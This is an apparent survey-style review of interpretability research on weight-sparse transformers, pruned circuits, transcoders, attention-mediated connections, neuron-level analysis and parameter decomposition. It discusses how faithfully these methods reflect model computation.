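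The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons, or channels that a component reads or writes) and nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
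2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
3. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. They are less optimistic about their other two examples. The main parts of a circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 connections. The main parts of a circuit that counts brackets have 283, and the parts left out of its description have another 1,217.

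Across the tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit for a task, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

The bracket circuit was a more demanding test because it predicts specific mistakes. The model must close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average also depends on the length of the text, so two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same value (0.05) as one among 20. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, which it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect, and Gao and colleagues used one to make the model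 close a flat list with two brackets. The complete model made these mistakes, so the circuit describes more than the pruned version.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists scale and computation as obstacles. In a post with the same title as the paper by Gao and colleagues, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team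 considers it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way, and hopes instead to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3.

### Tidy circuits that the model may not use

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori mostly replicated the main result of Gao and colleagues. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the paper also reports four signs that pruning can misrepresent the model.

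One test used a nonsense task. The model normally continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is Mia. Drori pruned the model to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the method does favour real behaviour to some extent. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task that training would not have rewarded.

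Pruned circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the original model. In the original, an attention head attends from the last word back to the name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every word, but the circuit still succeeded because it kept only signals that fire on names. Individual nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one.

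The most serious problem was that many pruned circuits failed on new prompts. Drori pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong because they used only the second rule.

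Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful to the model. They argued that replacing activations with averages is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This argument is reasonable for a random set of deletions, but pruning searches for the best set, and a search can find combinations that happen to produce the right answer even if very few exist.

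However, Drori's experiments were not an exact repeat. Drori set the deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages because that usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post reported generally finding that averages gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

Another commenter had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, and suggested a stricter test. Someone chooses the nodes to keep, and an adversary then switches back on whichever of the others raise the loss most. A circuit that works only because the effects of certain deletions cancel out should fail. The adversary needs limits, though, or it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

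Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also found problems with circuits from a sparse model. On two of their four tasks, removing the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the model evidently did not depend on the circuit. But only about 68% of their model's weights were zero, and they chose its circuits by a different method, so this is weak evidence against the circuits that Gao and colleagues found.

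The objection applies most strongly to circuits that nobody has checked beyond the task used to find them. It is much weaker against the bracket circuit, which was used to correctly predict new mistakes by the complete model. It is stronger against the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller, because pruning produced every circuit in that comparison. Drori faults the pruning method, not sparse training, and recommends repeating the comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits.

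### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model. They found the passages where removing a weight changed the model's predictions most and gave them to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs to describe when that weight matters. A program might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

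To score a program $f$, they switched the weight back on only where $f$ was true:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

Here $\text{CE}_0$ is the original loss, $\Delta\text{CE}$ is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where $f$ is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. They also calculated a reverse score, with the weight restored only where $f$ is false. A weight passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its reverse score was at most 0.25, and $f$ was true on at most half of the tokens.

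They tested each description on text that had played no part in writing it. The stricter result below counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples was reliably high:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
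| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The order of the models stayed the same across different thresholds and regardless of which of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the percentages changed considerably.

The gap between the top and bottom rows probably has several causes. Pythia-70m was trained on text much more varied than Python code, and none of its sampled weights had a large effect on the loss, which makes those weights harder to describe reliably. Drori's two models were trained on the same stories, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is better evidence that sparsity helps.

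The input weights of one neuron in Drori's sparse model reveal details that a label based on activations alone would mostly miss. Judged by its activations, the neuron detects verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six excite the neuron on speech verbs, three suppress it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one suppresses it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and three to more specific patterns, such as the word "as".

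Not all 20 weights passed the test, though. The one for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27, and its role seems clear mainly because it fits with the others. The remaining 66 weights had effects too small to measure on that text. So even in a model with about 98% of its weights at zero, most of this neuron's nonzero input weights seem to have very little effect.

A passing score shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. The programs can test only nearby tokens, so the method misses weights that depend on meaning or distant context. The low scores for dense models are for their original weights, so they don't show that virtual weights between transcoder features are equally hard to explain.

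### What carries over to dense models

Sparse models show that a network can perform simple language tasks with few connections, many of them readable. They don't show that a dense model performs the same tasks in the same way, because training forced the sparse models to use simple circuits. Gao and colleagues found some evidence of a resemblance, since dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as expected if they used the same bracket circuit. But a model that counts brackets in another way might also fail on long lists.

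Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These tests show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they connect it in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study interference weights in dense models, which would address that question more directly.

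Yan and colleagues replaced each attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small with the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the remaining values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start. It needed less than 1% as much text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself. Sparse connections can therefore approximate a dense model with fairly little additional training text. But many different factorizations could do so, and a sparse one may not correspond to the steps the model uses to compute its answer.

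Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, showed that a dense network's weights can be unreadable even when there is a simpler computation underneath. They built a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but allowed only eight to be active on each token, which made most of the neurons easy to interpret. They then trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate one of these layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones, and its weights reflected the mixture.

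That computation is hard to recover. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one of the original sparse MLPs, with as many features as the MLP had neurons and the same number active at a time. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder vector was 0.71, or an angle of about 45°. For an SAE, the average was only 0.47. The researchers did not compare virtual weights, but errors this large in the vectors could substantially change many of those weights, even in a model whose true units are known.

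## Whether features are the right units, and what direct connections leave out

Filters for interference only select from connections already in a diagram. They can't repair a badly learned feature or add a route that the diagram leaves out, and the largest omission is attention. Even a perfectly filtered diagram could therefore be misleading.

### Connections through attention

A direct virtual weight describes influence at a single token position. To influence a feature at a later position, a source feature has to go through an attention head. Whatever a head brings over from an earlier token, it multiplies by its output-value (OV) matrix, written $W_{OV}^{h}$ for head $h$. If $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector, the connection through that head is

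$$V_{st}^{h} = \big\langle W_{OV}^{h}\,d_s,\; e_t \big\rangle$$

If the head gives the source's token an attention weight of $\alpha$, the source adds $\alpha\,a_s V_{st}^{h}$ to the target's pre-activation.

For example, suppose the source feature's decoder vector is (1, 0) and the target feature's encoder vector is (0, 1). The direct virtual weight is zero because the vectors are at right angles. If the head's OV matrix swaps the two coordinates, it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the connection through the head is 1. A source with activation 2 then contributes 1.8 if 90% of the head's attention is on the source's token, but only 0.02 if 1% is.

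Influence can also pass through several heads in turn. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues add up every route between two features:

$$J = \sum_{p}\,\prod_{i}\pi_i$$

At each step of a route $p$, the signal either stays in the residual stream unchanged or goes through a head, which multiplies it by that head's attention weight and OV matrix. On a single prompt, the attention weights are known, and one backward pass adds up all the routes.

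A global diagram can't use this shortcut, because attention weights change from prompt to prompt and each route needs its own entry. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A signal going from the first MLP to the last passes 11 attention layers, and at each one it can stay in the residual stream or go through one of the 12 heads. That gives 13¹¹ routes, or about 1.8 trillion, for a single pair of features. Most of them are probably negligible, but we can't tell which ones from the model's weights alone.

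### Aunt Sally

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate what is missing with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Even a two-layer model with no MLPs can do this, using what researchers call an induction head:

1. At "Sally", a head in the first layer copies over information about the previous token, so the stream there records that "Aunt" came before.
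2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head looks for a token that followed an earlier "Aunt", and finds "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises that token's score.

In the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on this prompt, features for the token "Sally" connect to features that promote "Sally" and to the logit. These connections cover only the third step. The graph doesn't show why the model outputs "Sally" rather than another word from the prompt.

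Adding OV connections to a global diagram wouldn't help much. An induction head copies almost any token it attends to, so its connections would link "Sally" to "Sally", "sad" to "sad", and so on. These connections would be correct, but they would leave out the rule that determines which token the head attends to, based on what came before.

The same gap can leave a more complicated decision out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct was missing. They then found three features that fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were important. Their account of how the features direct attention was partly a guess.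 Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

### Explaining where a head attends

How much one token attends to another depends on the features at both, as in the query and key calculations by Liu and Deng. Before the softmax, a head's score for the two tokens is a sum over pairs of features, and each pair contributes

$$a_q\,a_k\; d_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{h}\,d_k$$

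where $q$ is a feature at the token that is attending, $k$ is a feature at the token it might attend to, and $W_{QK}^{h}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the Aunt Sally example, the important pair is "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt".

The softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so a token's score alone doesn't determine how much it gets. A token with a high score gets nearly all the attention if the other scores are low, but only half if one other token scores equally high. With 10 million features, a single head could also have up to 100 trillion feature pairs. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share one behaviour, so a table of the pairs for any one head could mislead.

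A Transformer Circuits Thread note on HeadVis, a tool for visualising attention heads, gives further reasons why heads are harder to study than neurons. A head's matrices have high rank, so it can do many things at once, and its activity extends over the whole text.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adds the result to attribution graphs, which still describe one prompt at a time. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few shared subspaces in which queries and keys line up, which avoids listing every pair of features. Another proposal on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the multitoken transcoder, gives each learned feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.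 A single feature could then represent a behaviour that several heads share, but researchers would still have to explain the patterns in the mixture.

### Matching the output by another method

Transcoders learn to reproduce an MLP's output, and there may be more than one way to do that. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list.

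Suppose every legal citation in a transcoder's training text contains both a section sign and a year. The MLP might detect citations by the section sign, while the transcoder learns to detect them by the year. The two would agree on all of that text, but the transcoder's virtual weights would come from features for years, which the model doesn't use for this purpose. TWERA wouldn't reveal the mistake, because features for years do fire together with the citation feature. The mistake would show up only on text with a year and no section sign. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a CLT with no error on its training text could have this problem.

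Unusual text also exposes gaps in what a CLT has learned. When Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an "error node", which represents activity the CLT failed to reproduce. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which transcoder features correspond to something in the original MLP. They found that many are "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up from 6% of a transcoder's features in the smallest model to 37% in the largest, but account for 58% to 83% of the activations. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

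The neuron features also account for most of the transcoders' faithfulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP for one layer of Gemma 3 4B respond to very small changes in the input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3 out of 1 for agreement with the MLP. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.

They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features had a close match in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In those with a million features, only 22,000 had a match. The matched features produced 30% of the activations in the smaller transcoder and 14% in the larger. This is a serious problem for a wiring diagram, because a connection can't be reproduced without the features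 it joins.

The training method may be partly responsible. In these transcoders, many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting directions. With a different training method, most of the features in use moved well away from their starting directions, and a substantial number that didn't match any neuron still reappeared in a second run.

### Features that split

Larger dictionaries tend to split one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the CLT grew. In a related problem, called absorption, a general feature stops activating in some cases that a more specific feature covers, so a feature for US cities might become one for "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

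Both problems change the diagram even if the model stays the same. If a source feature and a target feature each split into ten, one connection can become as many as 100, and each may be too weak to stand out. Absorption leaves gaps, so the connections of the general "US cities" feature would leave out New York.

Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Smaller dictionaries split features less but capture less of the model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers need features at several levels of detail, which some SAE variants are already designed to provide.

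### Numbers on a circle

Splitting could do more damage when a concept has a geometric shape. Suppose a model places the final digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36° apart. It can then use one rule, adding angles, to find the final digit of the sum for all 100 pairs of digits. For 6 + 9, the angles 216° and 324° add up to 540°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the position of 5.

A transcoder feature fires when its input lies far enough in one direction, so it can respond to only part of a circle. Covering the whole circle takes many features, which might look like the lookup features in the addition study. The resulting diagram could omit the rule even if every connection in it were correct.

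The circle would also make interference harder to identify. Neighbouring digits have a cosine similarity of 0.81, so a feature that reads the direction for 5 also responds strongly to 6. Under most definitions for toy models, that response would count as interference, even though the overlap is part of how the model represents numbers.

Transcoders don't always lose this kind of structure. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons write to a small shared subspace and are organised by the intervals at which their activity repeats. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar structure in three transcoders for the model. Most of the features that wrote to the subspace were copies of these neurons, and removing the copies' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

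Researchers at Anthropic argue in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features "with little change", as long as the model still represents things by adding vectors. A connection between two circular features, for instance, could be a two-by-two matrix instead of a single number. But researchers would first have to find the circular features, and ordinary transcoders have no units for them.

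In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the assumption about adding vectors. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the model's activations. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. Virtual weights are still exact for a target's pre-activation, but these results make it doubtful that one label fits a direction at every strength. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the directions that models use on ordinary text may be more consistent.

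### Going back to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model. They have no reconstruction error, and they don't depend on how someone trained a dictionary.

In older models, each neuron has one input vector and one output vector, so the virtual weight between two neurons is a single inner product. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron takes two readings of the stream, $g$ and $u$, and has the activation $\sigma(g)\,u$. Here $\sigma(g)$ is close to zero when $g$ is very negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is large. Each source therefore has two virtual weights to the neuron, and the effect of each depends on the value of the other reading. If $g$ is large and a source raises it by 1, the activation rises by about 3 when $u$ is 3, but not at all when $u$ is 0.

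For strong activations there is a useful approximation:

$$\sigma(g)\,u \;\approx\; g\,u \;=\; \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big]$$

The sum of the two input vectors then acts as an encoder vector for the neuron's positive pole, and their difference as one for its negative pole. This approximation allows researchers to calculate one virtual weight per pole, but it is less accurate when the neuron is weakly active.

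The output side is simpler. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. In the first part of their study, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

Looking at a neuron's outputs can also explain why it responds to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In both cases it promotes the token "John", though its incoming connections alone might look like a mixture of a real role and interference.

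Cammarata makes a similar argument about a famous circuit he helped discover. In an image model, a car feature connected to a set of dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the model was storing "car" among unrelated neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

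He thinks most neurons that still seem polysemantic have grown from one role into related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Anyone who labelled it "iy" would probably dismiss a connection from "yourself" as interference. But someone could also use this explanation to excuse real interference, because a chain of associations can link almost any two things.

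Tigges and colleagues offer a stricter test by using descriptions of neurons to make predictions. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results support the descriptions but not the connections between neurons, which Tigges and colleagues studied separately. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and found that most neurons have one main role. If a neuron has several roles, a global diagram would merge them and wouldn't show which inputs belong to which role.

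Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of only about 100 neurons controls a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task, though they traced the circuit with gradients, not global weights. Facts seem to be more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A diagram that kept only the strongest connections could miss a fact stored this way.

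The number of active neurons also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about 20-fold, so the number of possible pairs among them would rise about 400-fold.

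Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, still treat most neurons as mixtures. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions without running the model. Each direction gives extreme scores to a small set of tokens. To test the directions, they had a language model describe each one and write matching text, then checked whether the neuron fired more strongly on that text than on other text. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% of matching SAE features. Each direction could have its own connections, which might separate the roles that a neuron combines.

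None of this removes interference. In Turner and colleagues' model, 1,024 neurons write to a 256-dimensional stream, so their output vectors have to overlap. Turner and colleagues hope that harmful connections between tokens, like the one from "IN" to "utions", will convince readers regardless of which units they prefer.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a method called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

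$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece outputs $U_c$ scaled by the inner product of its input with $V_c$. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

A second network predicts which pieces the model needs on each token. Training rewards it for marking as few pieces as possible as needed, but the model's output must stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or completely removed. As in the stricter test suggested for pruned circuits, an adversary searches for the combination that changes the output most.

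This rule should prevent splitting. Suppose VPD replaced one piece for "during" with two full-strength copies, one for legal text and one for sports. On legal text, the sports copy would count as unneeded, so the output should be the same with or without it. But keeping it would double the effect, so the split would fail the test.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD's pieces split less than transcoder features and are about as interpretable. Under standard training objectives, they also reproduce the model's behaviour better for a given number of active pieces. VPD also works on attention, where it produces interpretable pieces that span several heads. The researchers also edited the pieces involved in predicting emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

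The connection between a piece that writes to the residual stream and a later one that reads from it is again an inner product, $\langle U_c, V_{c'}\rangle$. Inside an MLP, however, the nonlinearity lies between the pieces of the first matrix and those of the second, so no single number describes their connection on every input. Transcoders were designed to remove this obstacle. Bushnaq and colleagues trace interactions between pieces on particular inputs, which does not solve the problem of drawing one diagram for all inputs.

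Turner and colleagues expect the connections between such pieces to contain similar kinds of interference. They haven't measured it, but the expectation is reasonable because VPD allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, and when there are that many, their vectors have to overlap. The adversarial test limits how much harm the overlap can do on the training text, but it doesn't prevent large connections between pieces that are never needed together, and those connections are what make a diagram hard to read.

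### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders can pick out specific concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. In the text that activated it most, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several roles. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for "red".

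Neurons also look most interpretable at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at those activations, but clearly less interpretable across their full range. Turner and colleagues report that weights between features are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons, citing the 2023 study of a one-layer model. That model was small and had an older design, so the comparison may not hold for the gated neurons that Cammarata and others studied.

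It is less clear whether the model itself uses the extra concepts. A transcoder feature for "red" could be a summary of three neurons without being a step in the computation. The summary can still be useful if its connections predict what those neurons do together.

Researchers may not have to choose between neurons and transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder whose encoder vectors started as slightly altered copies of the neurons' input directions. The share of features whose encoder vectors stayed fairly close to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster than one with a random start.
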